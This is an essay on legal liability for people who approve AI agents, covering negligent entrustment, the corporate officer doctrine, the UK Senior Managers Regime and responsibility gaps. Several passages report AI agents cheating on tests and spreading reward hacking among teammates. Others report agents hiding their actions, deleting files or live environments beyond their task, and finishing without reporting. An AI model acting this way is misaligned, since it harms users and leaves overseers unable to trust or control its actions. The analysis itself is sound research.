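Some American states hold car owners liable even if they chose the driver carefully. Section 388 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law makes an owner liable for the negligence of anyone who drives with the owner's permission. California has a similar statute but caps the owner's liability.

Florida's judges created the rule in *Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson* (1920), which classed the automobile as a "dangerous instrumentality". An owner who voluntarily lets someone else drive is liable for that person's negligence. Florida courts have since applied the rule to golf carts. They give little weight to the owner's restrictions. In *Susco Car Rental v. Leonard* (1959), a rental company was liable even though its customer had breached the rental contract by letting another person drive. The company would have escaped liability only if something like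 theft had occurred.

A similar rule for AI agents would be severe, because someone who gave an agent access to a system would be responsible for what it did there, even if it ignored instructions. But the rules for car owners have the same gap as vicarious liability, because the owner pays only if the driver was negligent.

Congress limited the strict rules in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, which protects companies that rent or lease vehicles as a business. A victim can no longer hold such a company liable merely because it owns the car. The protection does not apply if the company was itself negligent, so the company still faces a claim if its clerk rents a car to an obviously drunk customer. Developers that rent out agents by subscription might want the same treatment. Their case is weaker because a developer largely determines how its agent behaves, whereas a rental company like Hertz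 does not design its cars.

### When the employer has already accepted liability

A victim who sues a trucking company often makes two claims, one for vicarious liability and one for entrusting the truck to a bad driver. In some states the company can remove the second claim by admitting vicarious liability. In *McHaffie v. Bunch* (1995), a passenger injured in a collision with a tractor-trailer alleged that the company operating it had also been careless in hiring and supervising its driver. The company admitted liability for any negligence by the driver, but the jury still assigned it a separate share of the fault. The Missouri Supreme Court held that this was an error because, once the company had accepted liability for the driver's negligence, the other claim would only waste time and bring in prejudicial evidence about the driver's past.

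California adopted the same rule in *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011). Georgia's Supreme Court abandoned it in *Quynn v. Hulsey* (2020) because a state statute required juries to divide fault among everyone who contributed to the harm, including an employer that had chosen its driver badly.

The rule does not fit an AI agent well at present. A company cannot admit vicarious liability for a tort that the agent is incapable of committing, and the Missouri court left room for claims against an employer that do not depend on an employee's negligence. If a legislature made companies answer for agents as they do for employees, a company could admit vicarious liability at the start of a case. In a state that follows *McHaffie*, the jury might then never hear who approved the agent or why. That would spare the approver a public trial of the decision, but it would also conceal any recklessness in the approval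 process.

### The agent as driver and the agent as car

Entrustment can apply to AI in two ways. In the first, the agent is the driver. An approver gives it a password, a payment card or access to a database, and the agent causes harm with it. In the second, the agent is the car, and somebody gives it to a human who is unfit to use it. A company might let an untrained intern run an agent that can change live systems, or give an agent that is good at hacking to an employee it suspects of stealing data.

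The second version needs no new law, because the recipient is a person. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), uses it to defend negligence as the main basis for AI developers' liability. In one example, a developer considers its newest model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a trusted outside organization for testing. A malicious insider there steals the model and does harm with it. Proper inquiries by the developer would have revealed that the organization was compromised.

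Product liability would probably not help the victims in this example, because the developer never sold or commercially distributed the model. It might not help even after a sale, since the model could be working as designed. The developer was at fault for choosing that recipient. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about giving a powerful model to someone who evidently lacks the competence or disposition to use it safely. In these examples, the developer entrusts the model to someone. They are less useful for judging an approver who entrusts something else to an agent.

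To apply that first version, a court must decide whether the recipient has to be a person. Section 308 refers to "a third person" and section 390 to supplying a thing "for the use of another". Read literally, these phrases exclude an AI agent. But the reason for the rule does not depend on the recipient's legal status. Under the Restatement (Third), a child under five cannot be negligent, yet an adult who gives a four-year-old a loaded pistol clearly can be. The common law also considers what a dog's owner knew about its habit of biting, even though a dog is not a person.

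Some courts would still resist applying negligent entrustment to AI agents. In Texas, for example, the claimant must prove that the driver was negligent on the occasion in question, which could not literally be proved about software. The claimant could then argue ordinary negligence, on the ground that it was careless to give this agent this access. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes negligence as the general default in American law and counts both an agent's user and its developer among the possible defendants. Claimants should therefore lose little if they cannot use the entrustment label, since section 19 already treats the doctrine as a form of negligence.

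### Test results as a warning

A human driver has a license and perhaps a record of convictions. An agent's nearest equivalent is its record in tests, which outside testers have begun to publish. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched on 1 December 2026, measures, among other things, how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

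The test puts each model through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes fooling the scoring software and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. Faisal reports that in one run, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

The published score is an average over 25 scenarios that researchers chose because an agent might cheat in them, so these percentages are not the rates at which the agents would cheat at work. Most jobs in a company may offer no opportunity to cheat. To estimate the number of harmful incidents, a company would also need to know how often its jobs resemble the test and how often cheating hurts anyone.

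Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs a month, one job in 200 offers a temptation like those in the test, and one in ten acts of cheating harms somebody outside the company. The agent would face 50 tempting jobs a month. If it cheated on 62.8% of them, it would cheat about 31 times and cause about three harmful incidents a month. At 0.8%, it would cheat less than once a month and cause one harmful incident about every two years. If only one job in 20,000 were tempting, harmful incidents would be a hundred times rarer at either rate. The ratio between the two agents would stay the same, as long as the test scenarios were a fair sample of the temptations in the company's work.

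An agent's test score may not be a reliable guide to its fitness, because its surroundings can change its behavior a great deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and the shared record of their teammates' work was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. An agent with a good score might therefore behave much worse in a team where another agent has already cheated. The scores are also imprecise: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

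A score can still serve as a warning. Three convictions for drunk driving give a car owner who knows about them a good reason not to lend the car, even though the driver may get home safely on most nights and the owner cannot tell from the convictions how many crashes to expect per thousand miles. Ramakrishnan points out that courts already look at overall accident rates and the quality of training when employers face claims for negligent hiring or supervision. A court can do this without understanding the inside of a model, just as it can without understanding an employee's brain.

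American evidence law also makes it easier to use a score in this way. An opponent can object to an outside statement as hearsay if it is offered to prove that it is true, but not if it is offered only to show that the defendant had received a warning. It would therefore matter less that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, because a source with a financial interest can still put a reader on notice, and a prudent reader would then ask for better evidence.

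The warning counts against an approver, though, only if it existed when the approver signed. A result published in December 2026 cannot show what an approver should have known in October. The warning should also concern the same model, since a developer may replace one version with another, and it should concern a kind of misconduct that could cause the harm in question. A score for flattering users would be weak evidence of whether an agent deletes files. If the warning arrives after the sign-off, negligent retention may apply instead. An employer that learns that a driver has started drinking must take back the keys, and a company that learns something similar about an agent should restrict its access.

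### Warnings about agents in general

Less specific warnings have been public for longer. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported that all five leading models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had cheated on a set of security tests. The institute regards its counts as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss some cases. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a research organization that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and took steps to hide something.

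Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers a much larger set of 3,607 user reports of misbehavior from public posts, including 622 of destructive actions. An AI classifier sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. The collection can't provide a rate of misbehavior because the number of jobs that went well is unknown. Still, it makes it hard for a software company to argue in late 2026 that it had no idea an agent might destroy something.

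But general warnings can't be enough to prove unfitness, or everybody who approved any agent would be negligent. Car owners know that all drivers make mistakes, and the law still lets them lend their cars. General knowledge should instead affect the precautions a reasonable approver takes. Anyone who knows that agents sometimes delete things should check that backups exist. Showing that the approver should have refused altogether takes more specific evidence, about this agent or this kind of work.

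### The approver who had no warning

Entrustment has an important advantage over the other analogies because it focuses on the sign-off itself and what the approver could find out at that point. An approver who ignored a bad test result is at fault even if the agent later worked too fast for any human to supervise, while a careful approver is not at fault just because the agent later did something terrible. The view also gives companies a reason to collect evidence before authorizing an agent and to give it only the access that evidence supports.

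A drawback of this view is that neither an approver who had no warning nor a company that made reasonable inquiries is liable. A new agent may have no record. If it harms a stranger the first time it fails, the stranger has nobody to sue for negligent entrustment, however much the company gained from using the agent. Vicarious liability would make the company pay in such a case if a careful employee would have avoided the error.

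A rule that bases liability on knowledge can also discourage people from learning about risks. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to deter developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, and he considers this problem serious enough to require regulation before release. Someone who approves an agent has a similar reason not to read the test report. The "should know" standard reduces this problem because deliberate ignorance no longer protects them. But it works only if courts require an inquiry, as they did in *Ponticas* but refused to do in *Osborn*.

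Even if there was a duty to inquire, the claimant must show that inquiring would have made a difference. If a manager didn't read a test report that was favorable, that failure did not cause the harm. Causation is harder to show when the manager never ran a test, because nobody knows what it would have found. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the proof of causation in such situations. In cases about missing product warnings, for instance, some courts presume that the user would have followed a proper warning. A similar presumption would be fair against a company that could have tested its agent cheaply, but less fair against a manager who had no means of running the test.

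### What Alice and Dana had reason to know

Alice entrusted her agent with a link to her personal details and a payment card. The agent harmed Z by breaking into Z's servers, not by misusing the card. Alice gave it a goal and a reason to obtain the document, but its ability to break in came from the model and the tools Company Y had supplied.

She also had no specific warning. An attentive consumer might have learned from a month or two of mainstream headlines, such as Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026), that agents sometimes take unauthorized actions online, but not that her own assistant would commit a burglary to book a class. She resembles the father in *Donaldson* more than the one in *Newton*, because she set a clear rule and nothing suggests that the agent had broken it before. She should not be liable for entrustment.

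Z has a better argument against Y, which chose the model, gave it control of a computer and could test how it reacted when a task was blocked. Ramakrishnan would go further in a claim against the developer. He proposes that developers owe a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, even when the loss is only financial. When an agent malfunctions this clearly, he would let the claimant reach a jury without other evidence of carelessness. Breaking into a server is a good example of such behavior.

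In Dana's case, the agent used the access she had approved, so negligent entrustment fits the facts better. Whether she is liable under it depends on what she had seen when she signed.

| What Dana knew, or could easily learn, before signing | Was approving production access careless? |
|---|---|
| Nothing bad about this agent, and her security team had tested it | No |
| Only that AI agents in general sometimes delete things | Not if she made sure there were backups or limits on deletion |
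| A published test in which this model often destroyed other people's files | Probably, if checking the model was part of her job |
| An internal trial in which the agent deleted live data | Yes, unless somebody had fixed the problem |

The known facts do not put Dana in either of the last two rows. It is also unclear whether she had control in the sense of section 308. If the company had already decided to use the agent and would have found another signature, withholding hers would not have prevented its use. The customer's claim against her could also fail because section 390 covers physical harm to people or property, and a court might treat deleted data as a purely financial loss.

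The customer should therefore focus on the company, which chose the agent, decided how much access the job required and could have asked the developer for test results. If the company gave the agent access to customers' data without making any inquiry, *Ponticas* is a strong analogy for holding it negligent. The company might also have entrusted the agent to the wrong person, for instance by letting an untrained engineer start the maintenance job. If it made neither mistake and the agent had a clean record, then under this view the customer can rely only on its contract.

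## The view that a named person should sign and answer

Courts applying the law on human delegates look for a responsible person after the harm, and sometimes they find nobody. The approver may have had no warning about the agent, and the company may have made every reasonable inquiry. An organization could avoid this by choosing the person beforehand. On this view, no AI agent should act autonomously until a named person has signed for it and agreed to answer for what it does.

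### Why a name might help

Decisions in large organizations often can't be traced to any one person. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's data. The team that configured it says it followed management's instructions, the security team says it checked the risks on its list, and management says it relied on both teams. All of them may be telling the truth, which leaves the customer with nobody to blame.

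Sharing responsibility also weakens the incentive to check. Suppose testing an agent properly would take $1,000 of a manager's time and prevent $4,000 of expected harm. If five managers expect to share the consequences equally, each stands to lose only $800, so none of them has enough reason to run the test, whereas a manager who had to answer for the whole $4,000 would.

A name is also useful after harm occurs, because investigators know whom to question and the person who signed has a reason to keep records that explain the decision. If a company can't find anyone willing to sign, that is a warning about the project.

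Regulators think this works in practice. In October 2025 David Geale, a director at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that financial firms were adopting AI cautiously because "somebody is on the hook" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). But the FCA runs the rules he was praising, and he gave no figures.

The person who signs can also be too cautious. If an agent would save a company $500,000 a year, but the manager who signs for it would get no share of the savings and one failure would end her career, she might refuse it even though it is safer than the people it would replace.

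### The responsible corporate officer

Some American executives have faced criminal liability on roughly this basis since *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged manufacturers' drugs under its own label and shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded. A jury convicted Dotterweich but not the company, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It held that anyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment committed the offense, even if they didn't know anything was wrong. The majority reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the burden on people who could at least find out about the danger, because the public could do nothing to protect itself. The dissenters objected that there was no evidence of personal guilt.

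The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse, after earlier warning him about similar conditions in Philadelphia. Park checked that a subordinate was dealing with the problem, but inspectors returned and still found signs of rodents. At trial, Park testified that he could have done nothing more constructive. The jury convicted him, and the court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

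The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. According to the headnotes that the FDA publishes with the opinion, executives must correct violations and, above all, put measures in place to prevent them. The offense does not require awareness of wrongdoing. The law requires great vigilance but not the impossible, so an executive may argue at trial that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

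The law firm Kelley Drye calls this vicarious criminal liability in *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine*. The label is misleading because the executive answers for his own failure to use his power, not for a subordinate's crime. The distinction matters because the penalties can include prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg producer whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

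The defense of powerlessness is narrow. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), mice got into a food warehouse after someone plowed a nearby field. The executive responsible for the warehouse blamed the plowing and a janitor who had ignored his instructions to clean up. The appeals court held that he should have anticipated both problems. Quoting *Park*, it said the doctrine covers people with responsibility and "power commensurate with that responsibility".

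Suppose a food company lets an AI agent manage its pest control, and the agent cancels the exterminator's visits to meet a savings target, although it was instructed never to cancel them. Under *Starr*, the company's president would have trouble relying on that disobedience as a defense, because someone with that much authority can arrange for a human to inspect the warehouse. The president would have a better defense if no available precaution could have prevented the violation.

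The doctrine applies mainly to offenses involving public health and safety, where the legislature has chosen not to require intent, so it does not cover most harm from AI agents. Deleting a customer's data by mistake, for example, is not usually such an offense.

### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain has a broader system for finance. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided responsibility by claiming ignorance or saying that decisions were collective. Since 2016, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators must approve the appointment. The system now covers most financial firms.

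If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, can fine the manager or bar them from similar jobs. But the regulator must prove that the manager failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the breach, meaning the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Parliament originally meant to put the burden of proof on managers but changed its mind in 2016.

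A case about an ordinary computer system gives some idea of those steps. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA later fined Carlos Abarca, who had been the bank's chief information officer, £81,620. He had relied on the main supplier's assurances that the system was ready without making sure that the bank checked those assurances properly. A manager who approves an AI agent because its developer calls it safe could be making the same mistake.

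*Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), by Parliament's Treasury Committee, examined how the regime applies to AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks. It wanted the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 explaining, among other things, how much assurance senior managers need before they can rely on an AI system.

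A requirement to sign does not guarantee that the person who signs understands the risk. At the committee's earlier hearing, Geale insisted that "I did not understand it" would not be a defense. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the same hearing that, in a survey by the Bank and the FCA, only 34% of management felt they fully understood the models they were using. One committee member, Chris Coghlan, recalled auditing an investment bank's models of mortgage-backed debt in 2007 with no idea what was in them.

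Geale answered that a manager need not understand the code. A firm should know what result a product is supposed to deliver, test whether customers get that result, and act if they don't. This standard is workable for an AI agent that handles thousands of similar requests, because a bad pattern will show up in the results. It works less well for an agent that behaves properly for months and then does something disastrous once.

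In its April 2026 response to the committee, the FCA pointed to a 2024 document that explains how existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, apply to AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). In June the trade publication FOW (2026) reported that the FCA would publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year.

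The most detailed official analysis came in July, in a review that the FCA's board commissioned from Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) describes five roles for a human who works with AI. An operator uses the AI as a tool, and a collaborator works alongside it. In the "consultant" role, the human takes the AI's recommendations but makes the decision. An approver authorizes actions the AI has prepared. An observer lets the AI act within set limits and monitors the results.

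Mills thinks the regime works well in the first three arrangements. Once the human is an approver, it is still clear who is accountable, but the process becomes harder to oversee. An observer may struggle to prove they had any meaningful control. The regime works least well when sign-off is broadest, because a manager who grants a standing permission or approves deployment is closer to Mills's observer than to the approver, who authorizes particular actions.

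Mills nevertheless supports keeping the regime. None of the firms that responded to the review argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, though many wanted clearer guidance on reasonable steps. Personal accountability may also restrain firms that are racing to adopt AI, because a manager can't pass on the loss of a career as easily as a firm can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. *The Mills Review*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, points out that the review leaves the meaning of reasonable steps open, and CMS does not expect the planned reforms of the regime to settle it.

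### Singapore's division of responsibility

Singapore's voluntary framework for AI agents has the same aim but spreads the work among more people. At the launch in January, the country's digital ministry stressed that humans are "ultimately accountable" (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). In a section called "Make humans meaningfully accountable", IMDA, which wrote the framework, suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may access. Product teams build and test the agents, security teams protect them from attack, and users follow the company's policies and report problems.

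PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, uses a version of this for agents that draft internal reports. Each person involved answers for something they can do. A "use case owner" confirms that the task is suitable for AI and remains accountable for how the firm uses the system. Risk specialists advise on controls, developers handle updates to the model, and the staff who receive a draft check it before anyone relies on it.

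The framework also recommends giving every agent its own digital identity, so that the company can trace what the agent did. That identity should belong to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Human users should generally not be able to give an agent more access than their own, which prevents a junior employee from approving an agent with a senior employee's powers. If an action needs approval and nobody is available to give it, the system should refuse the action.

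These controls are sensible, but they don't always make a named person responsible. A department can't be dismissed as an employee can, and a supervising agent can't be held responsible at all, so either option may bring back the problem of many hands. PwC's arrangement is better because one person is responsible for the whole use, even though others do much of the work. The framework also warns that people may approve requests without thinking, and suggests that companies track how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond.

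### The responsibility gap

The person who signs can avoid liability under the officer doctrine by showing that prevention was impossible, and under Britain's Senior Managers Regime if the regulator cannot show that they failed to take reasonable steps. Both models therefore leave no one to blame when an agent does something unexpected even though everyone involved did everything right, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

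Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The maker of a conventional machine can often do this, and the operator takes over responsibility by using it according to the instructions. But a machine that learns from experience can change its behavior after it leaves the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and that society must give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

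Robert Sparrow developed the problem in *Killer Robots* (2007). In his example, an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they could not have predicted this choice. The more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. Blaming the weapon makes no sense because it cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow argued that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for deaths like these, so armies should not use such weapons.

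Sparrow's point about the officer applies to anyone who approves an AI agent's deployment. The broader the sign-off, the more freedom the agent has, and the less influence the approver has over the act that causes the harm. It is less clear that nobody is responsible. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that no such gap exists because our ordinary practices of holding people responsible are more varied and flexible than proponents of the gap assume.

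Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, whose article Mills cites, think there are really four gaps. It may be unclear who deserves blame, who can explain the decision to the people it affects, who must account for it to the public, or who has a duty to prevent harm. The distinction is useful because a signature might fill one gap without filling the others. For example, a manager who signs for an agent can take on a duty to explain what happened even if she doesn't deserve blame for it.

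### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. That person would then be open to blame and punishment, even if only the agreement connected him or her to the act. High office sometimes works this way already, as when a government minister resigns over a departmental failure that he or she did not cause.

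The proposal has several attractions. Someone who knowingly accepts a burden can't later complain of being surprised by it. A general who had to sign would want to see very good test results first. If nobody was willing to sign, the army would have a strong reason not to use the weapon.

Maximilian Kiener accepts part of this idea in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). He rejects the claim that a commander can take on liability to blame and punishment in advance. But he argues that people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI simply by saying so, much as they can give consent. They can do this before or after the harm, and the victims may then demand a proper response, such as an explanation.

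An agreement can also create a duty to pay, as when someone guarantees a friend's loan. Punishment is more difficult. In *Do We Believe in Penal Substitution?* (1997), David Lewis observed that nobody objects if a friend pays an offender's fine, but no court would let a friend serve the offender's prison sentence. Lewis thought this showed that people are of two minds about whether one person can take another's punishment.

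Blame seems even harder to transfer, because it depends on what a person did and knew. Suppose a manager carefully tests an agent, signs for it in March and promises to accept the blame for anything it does. If it does something in May that nobody could have foreseen, her promise does not make her testing in March any less careful.

A defender of Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the manager chose to sign, knowing that the agent was unpredictable, and so took a risk with other people's interests. If the risk was unreasonable, she deserves blame, but she would deserve it even if she had promised nothing. If it was reasonable, she is more like a careful driver who hits a child who has run into the road. The driver should stop, help and explain what happened, and will probably feel terrible, but most people would not say that the driver had done wrong. The case for agreeing to answer and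 pay for harm is therefore much stronger than the case for agreeing to take the blame.

Even a promise to pay may be unenforceable if the person who made it had no real choice. In *Credit Lyonnais Bank Nederland v Burch* (1997), a junior employee mortgaged her apartment and guaranteed her employer's debts without limit because her boss asked her to. She owned no part of the business, and nobody told her how much it owed. The Court of Appeal set the transaction aside, even though the bank's lawyers had recommended that she get independent advice. An employee who agrees to be personally liable for an AI agent would be giving a similar guarantee, but nobody could tell her how large the debt would be.

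Alice's agreement with Company Y is weak for much the same reason. She accepted terms that made her responsible for her assistant's unexpected actions, but she could not negotiate the terms, and Y knew far more than she did about what those actions might be.

### Dana's signature

Under the legal models, signing is not enough to make someone answerable. In *Park* and in the Senior Managers Regime, the person who answers is senior, can refuse or stop the activity, can spend the organization's money on preventing harm, and can avoid liability by doing everything the law requires. EU rules on human oversight of high-risk AI similarly call for overseers with training and authority. Dana, the engineering manager whose company's agent deleted a customer's data, signed a one-page form with few of these protections.

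| | Officer under *Park* | UK senior manager | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | Has authority over the operation | Holds a defined area of the business with a regulator's approval | Manages engineers |
| Power to refuse | Must have had power to prevent or correct the violation | Can normally stop an activity in his or her area | Unknown; the company might have asked another manager |
| Resources | Can direct staff and money to prevention | Can order tests and hire specialists | Unknown; the form was one page |
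| Defense | Was powerless to prevent the violation | Is liable only if the regulator proves a failure to take reasonable steps | None stated on the form |

Dana might have had more power than her form suggests. If she ran the production systems, controlled a testing budget and could have kept the agent out until she was satisfied, it would be fair to ask her why she approved it. Her employer could also discipline her if she had never looked at the tests. But if she signed because the company had already bought the agent and her own manager wanted it running by Friday, her signature mostly records someone else's decision.

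The company could fix this by asking a more senior executive to sign, or by giving Dana the authority and time to do the job. It should also tell her what she is accepting and confirm that she will be protected if she takes reasonable steps. Even then, she would answer to her employer, or to a regulator if her industry has such a regime. The officer doctrine and the Senior Managers Regime exist to prevent and punish violations. A victim who wants compensation normally has to claim against the company, as the customer would for the $200,000.

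## The view that sign-off turns the approver into a scapegoat

On this view, sign-off often makes the approver responsible for an AI agent without giving them much control over it. A manager who signs because somebody else has already made the decision may still get the blame when something goes wrong. Sign-off can also protect the executives and developers who had more control.

### The moral crumple zone

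Elish (2019) gave this problem its best-known name in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame, but that this protects the technology at the human's expense.

One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which had started automatically. This made the accident much worse. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. Newspapers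 mostly blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also concluded that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected. Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on this model because of icing, but not yet on this plane. One of the pilots raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. French investigators found problems with training and the system's feedback as well as the crew's responses, but American headlines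 focused on the pilots.

Elish claims that automation had moved control away from the pilots while the rules on responsibility stayed the same. The computer did most of the flying, and the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring it, but American regulations still made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counted as working properly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover went badly, the pilot was the only part of the system left to blame.

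Elish doesn't deny that the operators and pilots made mistakes, and acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. The paper is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. But Elish expects those perceptions to influence official inquiries, and fears that people who wrongly believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

The comparison with a pilot fits some approvers better than others. Someone with ten seconds to approve an agent's action while an alarm sounds is in much the same position. A manager who approves an agent's deployment usually has days to think about it and can ask questions, but will probably be doing something else when the agent fails.

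### Why organizations put a human in the loop

A human is "in the loop" if an automated system needs their approval before it acts. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers and companies want humans there for several different reasons, such as to correct errors, slow the system down or protect the dignity of the person whose case it decides. They also identify an accountability role, in which the human is there so that somebody can be liable. More cynically, such a person can be a "liability sponge" who takes blame that would otherwise reach the system's creators.

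A human who is supposed to correct errors needs time, information and the power to stop the system, while a liability sponge only has to be named as the person responsible. Crootof and colleagues also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human and assume the combination will automatically have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to consider the human and the machine as one system.

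*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a drug the patient should not take. The nurse whose job has become checking the chatbot gets the blame for missing the error. A company might deliberately set her up to take the blame, but this can also happen when it sincerely wants a second opinion and then gives her more recommendations than she can examine properly.

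### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but a television talent show was streaming on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down at the phone. It judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

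The NTSB also found serious failings at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, and its own software waited one second after recognizing an emergency to avoid braking for false alarms. A few months earlier, the company had stopped putting a second employee in its test cars, and its supervisors rarely checked the recordings of drivers at work. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the immediate cause and traced several contributing causes to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

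Blame began to fall on Vasquez well before the investigation ended. Elish recounts that within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault and raised the possibility of charging the backup driver. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

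*Unsafe at any AUC* treats Vasquez as a moral crumple zone. That is partly right, but she was not simply a scapegoat, because her whole job was to watch the road and she wasn't doing it. It seems unfair that only she was prosecuted, when Uber had created a job in which one person sat alone at night watching a car that almost never needed help. Uber did compensate members of Herzberg's family, with whom it reached a settlement within two weeks. When an AI agent does harm, it is likewise likely that the company will pay the compensation and an employee will be punished.

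### The outage at Amazon

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. This caused a 13-hour interruption in part of mainland China to a service that helps customers track their cloud costs.

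The engineers had authorized Kiro to make changes, but Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that nobody had authorized Kiro's judgment that deleting a live environment was the right repair. Kiro asks for permission before each action by default, but Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon's staff told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

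Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The misconfiguration reasonably explains how the agent got its access. But a human with the same access would have had to decide to delete the environment, and most engineers would have hesitated. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable".

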